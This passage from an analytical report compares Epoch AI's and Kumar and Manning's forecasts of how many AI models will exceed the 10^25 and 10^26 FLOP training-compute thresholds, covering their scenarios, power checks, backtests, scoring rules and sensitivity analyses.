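| Notable models released per year | Grows 18% a year, to 162 in 2030 | Yes |
| Models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute | Grows 11% a year, to 11 in 2030 | Yes |
| Spread of model sizes below the largest run | Same pattern as in 2010–2024 | No |

### The largest run

A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one training run. The first three inputs give the training compute of the largest run. The calculation is the same as the hardware formula for existing models, except that the number of chips comes from dividing the cluster's cost by the cost per chip.

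Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a cluster, roughly what the leading ones cost at the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking. At $36,000 each, the company gets about 83,000 chips, each capable of 990 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 3.3 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

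The $3 billion is the purchase price of the hardware, which the company can use for other work after the run. Renting the same number of chips for 100 days would cost about $360 million at the price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 per chip per hour.

Grok 3 provides a rough check on the formula. xAI trained it on at least 100,000 H100s, possibly for around 120 days, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI's electricity needs written with Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 4.6 × 10^26 in Epoch AI's list of models. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because Epoch AI's figure probably comes from much the same hardware data.

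To project the largest run to 2030, Epoch AI assumes that the best chips become about 1.4 times as fast each year but also somewhat more expensive, so performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. Runs also get longer, but competition limits this because a company that trains for a year may release its model after its rivals. Epoch AI expects even the longest runs to level off at about nine months.

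The historical trend in investment is much closer to the aggressive scenario than to the median one, although Epoch AI describes the median scenario as a continuation of the historical trend, with training compute growing 4.6 times a year and investment about three times. At that rate of investment growth, $3 billion would become about $730 billion in five years. Reaching the median scenario's $200 billion takes growth of only 2.3 times a year, while reaching the aggressive scenario's $1 trillion takes 3.2 times.

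With investment growing 2.3-fold a year, the largest training run grows about 3.4-fold a year and reaches 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year instead, it would reach 5.9 × 10^29 FLOP. The difference has little effect on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, since the largest run would be more than 1,000 times that threshold either way, but it matters more for higher thresholds like 10^28 FLOP.

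Recent data-centre growth suggests that the slower growth rate is more accurate. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3 times a year. The capacity of the largest cluster grows about 3.0 times a year in the median scenario, compared with about 3.9 times if investment tripled annually. The comparison is imperfect because a company may use only part of a data centre for a training run, or combine several. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is consistent with either growth rate.

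### Placing the other models below it

Epoch AI uses the notable models of 2010 to 2024 to estimate how much compute the other models will use. A typical model from 2024 used far more compute than one from 2012, so Epoch AI fits a growth trend and measures how far each model was above or below the trend at the time. It combines these distances into one distribution and rescales it so that the largest run has a value of 1. A model with a value of 0.01 has a hundredth of the largest run's compute, whatever the year.

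The resulting distribution has a few models near the top and many far below it. But in future, more developers might keep up with the leader if they can get enough chips, or fewer might if costs rise too far. Epoch AI therefore separately sets the number of models near the frontier (those trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date).

In the median scenario for 2030, 11 of the year's 162 notable models are near the frontier. If a forecaster raised the 11 to 20, nine models would move up from lower compute levels, but the total number of models and the size of the largest run would stay the same.

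The simulation then draws the year's models at random from the adjusted distribution and counts those above the threshold. Suppose the largest run uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 0.05 of that, so a model drawn at 0.2 (4 × 10^26 FLOP) is counted and one drawn at 0.03 (6 × 10^25 FLOP) is not. If the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, the cutoff falls to about 0.002 after two years. Many more of the year's models then exceed the threshold, even though the distribution has not changed.

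The total number of models determines how many draws the simulation makes. Epoch AI bases this total on notable models with compute estimates, whose number has grown 18% a year since 2010. Including models without estimates would make little difference by 2030, because it raises the starting number but lowers the growth rate. To show this, Epoch AI compares totals of 140 and 155 models for 2030, although its scenario uses 162 for that year, which is about one year's growth above 140.

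### The three scenarios

The table gives the inputs for 2030 and the resulting counts. Both rows for 10^26 FLOP are cumulative.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
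| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Companies finish the clusters they are already building, such as one with 400,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates at $17 billion, but don't build larger ones. Only one or two developers keep investing at that level, so only three models a year are near the frontier, which is the historical median. The number of notable models released each year rises by three or four annually instead of by a fixed percentage. Linear growth fits the data for 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does, but exponential growth fits better if the data start in 2000.

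In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars by automating much of the economy, so they pay for a $1 trillion cluster by 2030. Many developers stay close to the leader. Epoch AI also assumes that the number of notable models grows by 25% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2021. The number with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, but in this scenario Epoch AI assumes that the decline is entirely due to reporting delays.

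Epoch AI describes the outer scenarios as plausible extremes and gives neither a probability. It notes that some of the assumptions are not especially likely to occur together. The conservative scenario, for example, combines low investment with the concentration of compute in a few models, and both reduce the count. The 80% intervals around each scenario reflect uncertainty only in the three inputs that stay the same between scenarios, so they do not show how likely the scenario is.

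In the median scenario, about 10 models have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028. That means 20 new models in 2026 and 50 in 2027. To reach 235 by the start of 2030, developers would have to add another 155 in two years, or nearly 80 a year.

The annual count of models above 10^26 FLOP grows more slowly in percentage terms over time because it is limited by the total number of notable models. If that total grows 18% a year to reach 162 in 2030, there would be about 84 notable models in 2026, 99 in 2027 and 253 across 2028 and 2029. The share above the threshold rises from about a quarter in 2026 to half in 2027 and 61% across the next two years. Once nearly all notable models exceed the threshold, the annual count can grow only as fast as the total.

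### Checking the scenarios against the power supply

The scenarios specify the cost of only the largest cluster, so Epoch AI had to check whether the world could supply enough resources for all the models. In the median scenario, the models' combined training compute is about five times that of the largest run.

Epoch AI added up the training compute of every model projected for a year and calculated how many of the best available chips, running all year, would be needed to supply it. It then multiplied that number by the power each chip uses to get the total electricity demand. Power seemed to be the tightest constraint through 2030, ahead of chip supply and money.

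The first versions of the scenarios put the largest cluster at about $300 billion in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Both implied too much power in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered the figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion. The table shows the power needed for training after the change.

| | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median scenario | 1 GW | About 50 GW |
| Aggressive scenario | About 5 GW | About 700 GW |

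For comparison, Epoch AI cites an estimate of 11 GW for all AI data centres in 2024 and expects about 100 GW in 2030. In the median scenario, training would use half of the 2030 capacity, leaving the rest for serving users and running experiments. That split seems feasible, although the calculation leaves out failed runs and models too obscure to be notable.

The aggressive scenario is much harder to defend. Training alone would need seven times the expected capacity, and the hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, almost half of annual US economic output. Epoch AI calls the scenario "plausible but unlikely", partly because the highest estimate in a report by RAND, an American research institute, is also around 700 GW. But elsewhere Epoch AI says the forecasts in the same report range from 45 to 327 GW. If 327 GW is the relevant maximum, training would need more than twice the highest power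 forecast for all AI.

EPRI's study gives more detail on the 100 GW, starting from about 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and finding that several methods, including trends in chip production and company investment, imply growth of 60% to 70% a year. It also projects that the largest single run will need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The median scenario's $200 billion cluster fits this range, since it would need 7 to 14 GW at the ratios of cost to power for two other clusters. xAI's first Colossus cluster cost about $4 billion and drew 150 MW, while OpenAI's planned site in Abilene, Texas, needs 1.2 GW for 400,000 chips, or about $17 billion of hardware at Epoch AI's prices.

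The starting point now looks too low. Epoch AI has since estimated that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. Some of those chips may not have been running yet, but if AI capacity was close to 30 GW at the end of 2025, growth of 27% a year would bring it to 100 GW by the end of 2030. Power may therefore limit training less than Epoch AI assumed when it lowered its investment figures. The original $300 billion cluster would need about 75 GW for training, which might now pass the same check.

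### What the staff forecasts added

On 24 March 2025, thirteen Epoch AI employees forecast the cost of the largest cluster in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027. Each gave a median and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Epoch AI then chose scenarios that roughly matched the averages of these forecasts.

The employees' agreement shows that the scenarios seemed reasonable to people who study AI trends, but it provides little independent evidence that the scenarios are right. The employees knew the historical data that the scenarios extend, and people who expect a trend to continue will usually agree with an extrapolation of it.

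An earlier staff forecast affected the results more directly. In July 2024, the staff's 90th-percentile forecasts for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 averaged 25. To match that number, Epoch AI assumed in the aggressive scenario that 18% of notable models would be near the frontier each year, which gives the 56 near-frontier models in 2030. The scenario's count of 528 depends partly on what the staff considered a high outcome in 2024.

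### Comparing the two methods

The forecasts differ mainly in how they get the number of models. Epoch AI takes the number as an input and extrapolates it from the historical trend. Kumar and Manning start with a compute budget and calculate how many models fit within it.

The table compares the two forecasts' median counts of models above 10^26 FLOP. The start of one year in Epoch AI's forecast corresponds to the end of the previous year in Kumar and Manning's. Kumar and Manning's published forecast ends in 2028, so their last figure in the table is an extension calculated with the short formula for their method, assuming that training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 in 2029.

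| End of year | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 10 | 7 |
| 2026 | About 30 | 24 |
| 2027 | About 80 | 47 |
| 2029 | 235 | About 120 |

The forecasts are close while 10^26 FLOP is near the frontier, then diverge. They roughly agree on the largest model's share of the year's training compute, which is about a fifth in Epoch AI's median scenario and has a median of about 16% in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

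Epoch AI's forecast and Kumar and Manning's differ mostly in the number of medium-sized models, those above the threshold but without more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Epoch AI's median scenario adds about 50 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027. If the number near the frontier grows 11% a year to 11 in 2030, only about eight of the 50 are near the frontier and the other 42 are medium-sized. By the short formula, Kumar and Manning's forecast adds about 23 models that year, of which 15 are near the frontier and eight are medium-sized. Epoch AI therefore projects about half as many models near the frontier and five times as many medium-sized ones.

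A compute budget cannot settle this disagreement because medium and small models use so little of it. With an allocation gradient of 1, all models less than a hundredth the size of the largest together use 1% of the year's training compute. Developers could release twice as many of them with only 1% more compute. The budget strongly limits the number of models near the frontier, but the number far below the frontier depends almost entirely on the allocation gradient. Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be too low for these smaller models.

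Taking the number of models as an input is therefore more useful for a threshold far below the frontier. It is also easier to adjust. A forecaster who thinks the database misses half of all medium-sized models can raise the number directly, but would find it hard to judge the equivalent change to the allocation gradient.

Starting from the largest run also avoids having to estimate what share of all AI compute goes into released models. The cost of a cluster is easier to check, since companies announce large data centres and outsiders can estimate what they contain. A forecaster can model a plateau in investment by holding that cost constant from some year on, as Epoch AI does in the conservative scenario.

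The disadvantage is that the method can project more training than the world can support. Epoch AI found that its first scenarios needed too much power only by checking afterwards. In Kumar and Manning's method, by contrast, a larger top model automatically leaves less compute for the others. A forecaster who raises the number of models near the frontier in Epoch AI's method has to repeat the power check, because those models use most of the compute. Adding small models hardly changes the power needed.

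The number of notable models is also a questionable input for regulation, because the database leaves out many models far below the frontier. In the median scenario, the 10^26 threshold would itself be only about a thousandth of the largest training run by 2030. Epoch AI's count of 235 would then omit many smaller commercial models above the threshold, although American state laws would still cover their developers.

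## Checking the forecasts against what happened

For the end of 2025, Kumar and Manning's median forecast was seven models above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's was about ten. Outsiders can confirm only two, but the true number may well be higher because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. Anyone scoring these forecasts therefore has to decide how to treat models with undisclosed compute.

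### The two forecasts on matching dates

The table adds Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals to the two sets of medians. All counts are cumulative, and Epoch AI's counts for the start of a year appear under the end of the previous year.

| End of year | Kumar and Manning, median | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | About 10 |
| 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | About 30 |
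| 2027 | 47 | 27–81 | About 80 |

The intervals in the two forecasts mean different things. Kumar and Manning's should contain the outcome nine times in ten if their method is right and the database is complete. Each of Epoch AI's 80% intervals assumes that a particular scenario comes true, and Epoch AI doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. A count of 15 at the end of 2026 would be between the conservative and median scenarios, but nobody could tell how unlikely that result was under Epoch AI's forecast.

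All three of Epoch AI's medians fall within Kumar and Manning's intervals, though the last only barely does. Even an exact count of 80 models at the end of 2027 would not refute Kumar and Manning's forecast. The count would have to reach about 100 to clearly favour Epoch AI's.

### Tests on past years

Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023, and the 90% intervals contained every observed count. But they had chosen the ranges for the allocation gradient and the largest model share after looking at data from 2017 to 2023. For example, the simulation drew the largest model share for 2022 from a range that already included that year's actual value of 15%. The test shows that the method gives roughly the right counts when its inputs are roughly right, but not that anyone could have predicted those inputs.

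The comparison also cannot test the forecast's growth rate, because training compute in the database grew by a factor of 6.3 a year over the period that supplied the data, whereas the forecast assumes a factor of about 4.1. Four years is a small sample, too. If the years were independent, intervals that contain the outcome only 70% of the time would still contain all four outcomes about a quarter of the time.

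In a stricter test, Epoch AI fitted its forecasting model only to data up to 2022, then predicted how many new AI models in 2024 would exceed each of four high compute thresholds. The average error, measured against the database, was 5 AI models. When it used only data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5.

How bad these errors are depends on how many models there were to predict. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 17 models released in 2024 with more than 10^25 FLOP, of which 14 have a compute figure. An error of 5 is 36% of 14, and an error of 8.5 is 61%. But the errors are averages over four thresholds, and more models exceed the lower ones. The database had 44 notable models with compute estimates for all of 2023, and the errors are 11% and 19% of that number. The true percentages are probably in between.

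If the five-year percentages apply to the nearly 80 new models a year that Epoch AI projects for 2028 and 2029, the error would be roughly 15 to 50 models a year. Errors in the same direction would add up in the cumulative count.

The five-year test deserves some credit because it starts in 2019, before GPT-3, and so spans the shift to large language models. But both tests check forecasts for the same year, 2024, and the database was still missing some of that year's smaller models when Epoch AI made the comparison. Epoch AI also extended the past trend in training compute instead of deriving future compute from investment, chip prices and the length of training runs, so the tests provide no evidence about whether a company will build a $200 billion cluster by 2030.

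### Models above 10^25 FLOP

Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2024 was 23 models above the European threshold, and 24 were found. This was barely a prediction, since they published in April 2025 and gave the simulation the estimated size of 2024's largest model. Four of the 23 models were also already in the database. But the simulation got the other 19 about right, which is some evidence that it divides a year's compute among models sensibly once the size of the largest is known.

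The observed count has changed since then. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 21 came out before the end of 2024, or 22 if o3 counts from its announcement that December. Both counts are also within the forecast's 90% interval of 18 to 27.

The median forecast for the end of 2025 is 45 models, with an interval of 32 to 64. The list has 32 models in total, 11 of them from the first half of 2025, excluding Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Grok 4 raised the count to 33 in July, so it was already inside the interval with more than five months left in the year. If developers released another 11 models in the second half, the total would be 43. The count would exceed the interval only if they released more than 32 in that half, or if nearly all of the 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out were also above the threshold. The 2025 count therefore probably fell within the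 interval, though how close it came to the median is unknown.

The forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models, with an interval of 51 to 119. At two new models a month, roughly the pace of 2024 and early 2025, the total would reach 69. That is inside the interval, but it assumes a constant pace, while the forecast's distinctive prediction is that the number of new models per year rises from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported an expectation of tens of models within months. That would fit a rising count, but it is also a prediction, so it can't be used to test the forecast.

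### Models above 10^26 FLOP

So few models may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP that we can go through the candidates one by one. The table lists those with a published estimate of training compute.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis and confidence | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware and training time; high-precision | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's largest known training run | Yes |
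| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models; speculative | Possibly |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores; low-precision | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | About 10^27 | Forum estimate from available hardware | Probably |
| "Spud" (OpenAI) | About 10^27 | The same forum estimate | Probably |

The first four came out in 2025, so they are the candidates for that year's count. Grok 4 might not count separately, however. If xAI made it by further training Grok-3's base model, the two would count as one model under Epoch AI's rule of one count per training run.

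Two other models from 2025 probably do not count. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute reached 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute*.

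The confirmed count for the end of 2025 is therefore two, just below Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11. Adding Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 makes four, which is within the interval. The count would reach Kumar and Manning's median if three more models exceeded the threshold without a published compute figure, and Epoch AI's median if six did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has no compute estimate, could be one of them, and others could be among the leading closed models from the last months of the year.

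Epoch AI's forecast is harder to score because its report describes the models it covers in two ways. One passage bases the counts on notable models whose training compute Epoch AI can estimate. By that description, the outcome for 2025 was two or three, and the forecast of ten was much too high. Another passage includes any model that exceeds the threshold and would qualify for the notable-models database after release. That description also covers undisclosed models, so the result is still open. The second description is more useful to a regulator because a company's legal duties don't depend on whether Epoch AI can estimate its compute.

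For 2026, the count depends almost entirely on undisclosed models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, estimates the training compute of Mythos and Spud from hardware capacity. A site drawing 300 megawatts could run about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which would perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, three months of training would come to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The companies could have done this with part of their hardware, but the estimate doesn't show that they did. Such a run would exceed the 10^26 threshold by a wide margin. At 16-bit precision, which roughly halves the chips' speed, the total would still be six times the threshold.

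The list would grow to 11 names if it included the five leading OpenAI and Anthropic models from later in 2026 that have no public compute estimate. Some of them probably share a training run, and Spud may be the internal name of a model already listed. But the list contains no 2026 models from Google, xAI, Meta or any Chinese company. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 starts at 12, and there is no good reason to conclude that the true count is below 12.

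### Fewer large runs or fewer disclosures

At least part of the shortfall in 2025 was real. Two prominent models, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were apparently trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, though their developers could have trained something larger.

A shortage of training chips explains this only in part. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, which OpenAI also needed for serving users and running experiments. But a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 29,000 H100 GPUs, or 6% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI had enough hardware for several such runs but seems to have found better uses for it.

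If only three models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning would have been about right on the largest run but would have overestimated the compute that went into all the others. With a largest run of that size, the short formula for their method gives three models when the largest model share is about 54%, just above the top of the range they considered. All the year's released models would then have used about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in training, compared with the 2.3 × 10^27 that their growth rate implies.

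Disclosure probably matters more in 2026. Both confirmed models are from xAI, which has revealed more about its hardware than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If those three companies had each trained two models with as much compute as Grok 4, the confirmed count could still be two. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Grok 4's was still the largest run Epoch AI knew of at that point. Growth may have slowed, but it is unlikely to have stopped while companies were building much larger data centres.

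You's own prediction was more cautious. He told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If he is right, the forum estimate for Mythos and Spud is too high. Both models would still count towards the American threshold even if they used only a fifth of the estimated compute.

### Other forecasts

In July 2024, Epoch AI's staff estimated about a one-in-ten chance that more than 25 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The actual number was almost certainly lower, so the forecast passes, but this is a very easy test because a 90th percentile of 250 models would have passed too. We would need the staff's medians to tell whether they expected too many models, and the Epoch AI report does not give them.

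Forecasting platforms have asked about the largest training run, or whether any model has reached a given size, more often than about how many models exceed a threshold. The answers are only indirect evidence about the count, but how these questions were resolved shows how hard it is to score forecasts that depend on training compute.

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would conclude before 2026 that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Its 32 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report such models, probably because the government no longer had an obvious way to make the finding. Less than a month later, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates reached the threshold.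 If so, the forecasters were right that such a model would exist, but they received no score because the question had been annulled.

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, one option in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* was a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025. As the deadline approached, the question's creator asked traders for evidence either way. The option was still open in March 2026, with a price of 28%. Because the deadline had passed, that price reflected only doubt about whether such a model had existed by the end of 2025.

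Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* avoids this by asking whether Epoch AI will estimate that a run has exceeded 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Its creator plans to settle it around 1 January 2027 and should be able to do so from Epoch AI's publications. But the answer could be no either because nobody trained such a model or because the developer kept its compute secret. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks about a run of at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

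In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model above 10^26 FLOP and expected the first in 2024 or 2025 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. That prediction came true with Grok-3 in February 2025. Predicting when the first model will exceed a threshold is simpler than predicting how many will follow, because it requires only the growth rate of the largest run and no assumptions about every other developer.

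### How to score a forecast when much of the outcome is hidden

A scorer should write down the counting rule before looking at the data, and it should match the forecast's own rule as closely as possible. It has to settle at least these points:

- whether post-trained versions of the same base model count separately;
- whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total;
- whether a model enters the count when the developer announces it or when it releases it;
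- whether models without a compute estimate can count;
- on what date the scorer will read the database.

Epoch AI adds some models to its database months late, so someone scoring a forecast could check the database a year after the date in the forecast and save a copy that day in case definitions change.

The scorer then makes two counts. The lower count includes only models that are very likely above the threshold, and the upper count adds every plausible candidate. For the European threshold, the two 10^25 fields that DataHub describes can supply both counts. There are no such fields for 10^26, so the scorer has to use the database's lower and upper bounds on training compute.

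If a record has no bounds, the scorer can use its confidence grade instead for the lower count. Epoch AI's margin for "confident" records is a factor of three, so a model with that grade belongs in the lower count if its estimate is above 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This works badly for the upper count, because the margins for "likely" and "speculative" records are factors of 10 and 30. Either would make GPT-4 a possible 10^26 model, although reports of its training hardware suggest about a fifth of that amount. For the upper count, the scorer should also require some positive evidence, such as an outside estimate above the threshold, or a developer with enough hardware and a model that outperforms known ones of that size.

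A forecast was too low if the lower count is above its interval. It was too high if the upper count is below the interval, provided the scorer has searched every developer with enough hardware. It passes if both counts are inside. Any other result should be recorded as unresolved. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2025 is unresolved because the lower count of two is outside their interval and an upper count of four or more is inside.

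A scorer who needs a single number can give each uncertain model a probability and add them up. Claude Opus 4 has a 50% chance of being above 10^26 FLOP if its training compute is equally likely to be anywhere in Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4.5 has about a one-in-three chance if errors in benchmark estimates follow a bell curve on the same scale and average a factor of 2.2. With the two xAI models, the expected count is 2.8. Each company that might have trained an undisclosed model adds to that count, and the scorer should publish those probabilities separately because they rest on the least evidence. They would have to add up to 4.2 for the expected count to reach Kumar and Manning's median of seven.

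## Where the uncertainty comes from and how large it is

For a threshold far below the frontier, the forecast depends mostly on how developers divide their compute among models, and much less on how much compute they have. Both published forecasts include tests that support this, but the tests only vary assumptions within each method. They don't account for models missing from the data, changes in how developers use compute, or the effects of the rules themselves.

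### How far each assumption moves the 2028 forecast

Kumar and Manning reran their simulation several times, changing one assumption each time. The table gives the medians for the end of 2028, with 90% intervals for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Changed assumption | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more compute for small models (k between 0.5 and 0.7) | 359 (205–637) | 113 | 26 |
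| 70% to 90% of AI compute used for training | 221 (132–380) | 105 | 40 |
| Historical growth rate gets half the weight | 195 (115–363) | 101 | 41 |
| Historical growth rate gets a third of the weight | 178 (106–305) | 87 | 30 |
| None (main forecast) | 165 (103–306) | 81 | 27 |
| Historical growth rate gets a tenth of the weight | 150 (88–268) | 64 | 15 |
| All LMS values equally likely | 137 (88–287) | 68 | 26 |

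The allocation gradient, k, has by far the largest effect on the count above 10^25 FLOP. A lower k gives small models a larger share of the year's training compute, and the effect builds up over time. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median is 49 models at the end of 2025, only four more than in the main forecast, but 199 at the end of 2027, compared with 117 in the main forecast. Above 10^27 FLOP, the growth rate matters most, and k makes almost no difference because that threshold is still fairly close to the largest model in 2028.

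Kumar and Manning tried values of k below the historical range as a possible correction for small models missing from the database. A moderate correction would put k between 0.7 and 0.9, but their paper seems to print the wrong table for that range. The short formula for their method can fill the gap. For k below 1, it becomes:

New models above T in a year ≈ (k/LMS) × ((M/T)^(1−k) − 1) / (1−k)

With k at 0.6, the formula gives about 375 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, close to the simulation's 359. Raising k to 0.8 lowers the count to about 230.

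The growth rate has a much smaller effect. The different weightings correspond to average growth of 3.7 to 4.9 times a year. Between 2023 and 2028, the fastest of these rates produces nearly four times as much compute as the slowest, but only 30% more models above 10^25 FLOP.

The table overstates the effect of a larger training share. That version of the simulation gives 46 models for the end of 2024, but Epoch AI had found 24 by then. It then adds 175 models by the end of 2028, compared with 142 in the main forecast. If it started from the main forecast's 23 models, it would give 198 models for the end of 2028 instead of 221, about as many as the fastest growth rate gives.

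By contrast, the table understates the importance of the LMS, because the main forecast and the version with 137 models draw it from the same range, 0.05 to 0.50, and differ only in how often they draw low values. Changing the LMS itself has a much larger effect, as the short formula shows for 2028 with k at 1 and total training compute of about 10^29 FLOP.

| LMS | Models per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude from 10^25 to the largest model | New models above 10^25 in 2028 |
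|---|---|---|---|
| 0.079 | 29.2 | 2.9 | 85 |
| 0.158 | 14.6 | 3.2 | 47 |
| 0.316 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 26 |

Halving the LMS doubles the number of models per order of magnitude. It also halves the size of the largest model, but this moves it only 0.3 orders of magnitude closer to the threshold, so the year's count rises by 38. If developers instead had ten times as much compute and the LMS stayed at 0.158, the count would rise by only about 15. A twofold error in the LMS can therefore matter more than a tenfold error in total compute.

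### Epoch AI's test of its inputs

Epoch AI moved each of its six inputs from a low value to a high one while holding the others constant, then measured the relative change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The low and high values were the conservative and aggressive values for inputs that differ between its scenarios, and the 10th and 90th percentiles for chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs.

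In the first years, the most important input is the number of models near the frontier. This number hardly matters by 2030, because the frontier is then so far above 10^26 FLOP that most models over the threshold are far below the frontier. The total number of notable models becomes more important over the same period, as 10^26 FLOP goes from an exceptional amount of training compute to an average one.

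The distribution of model sizes affects the count throughout the forecast. Epoch AI compared the distributions from 2010 and 2017, which have very different shapes, and found that the choice between them can change the count by up to a factor of two. Investment has a smaller effect. Chip performance and the length of training runs have little effect, partly because Epoch AI's estimates of them are uncertain by only a factor of three to ten. Epoch AI gives the uncertainty about investment in 2030 as a factor of about 300, which seems to be a mistake, since its scenarios range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. Even a factor of 33 makes investment more uncertain than chip performance or the length of training runs.

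The two analyses agree more closely than their different inputs suggest. Kumar and Manning's allocation gradient and Epoch AI's total number of models and distribution of model sizes all affect the predicted number of models well below the frontier. The LMS and Epoch AI's number of near-frontier models both reflect how many developers keep up with the leader. Counting medium-sized models would therefore improve an estimate for 10^25 FLOP in 2028 more than predicting chip production would.

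### GPT-5 and the changing use of compute

Both forecasts assume that developers will train larger models as they get more compute. But OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

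The company had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until recently, most developers of language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the refinement that follows. Around September 2024, researchers developed reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models that made additional post-training much more effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could then spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

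OpenAI might have built an even better model by applying these techniques at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, post-training data and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure not to wait because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that companies have to trade off pre-training, post-training and inference (running models for users).

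This affects the American threshold much more than the European one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models were trained with less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's training compute. A model could therefore be among the world's best and exceed the European threshold several times over, but still be below the American threshold of 10^26.

Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and continued growth then makes the whole training run much larger. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although it thought a shortage of data or of suitable tasks for reinforcement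 learning could prevent this.

Large runs seem to have resumed in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). OpenAI used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are faster than the H100. Even at the H100's speed and 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Reaching 10^27 at that speed would take almost ten months, and Brockman did not say how long the run took, so the number of GPUs alone does not show whether Astra exceeded that level.

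### How developers divide their compute

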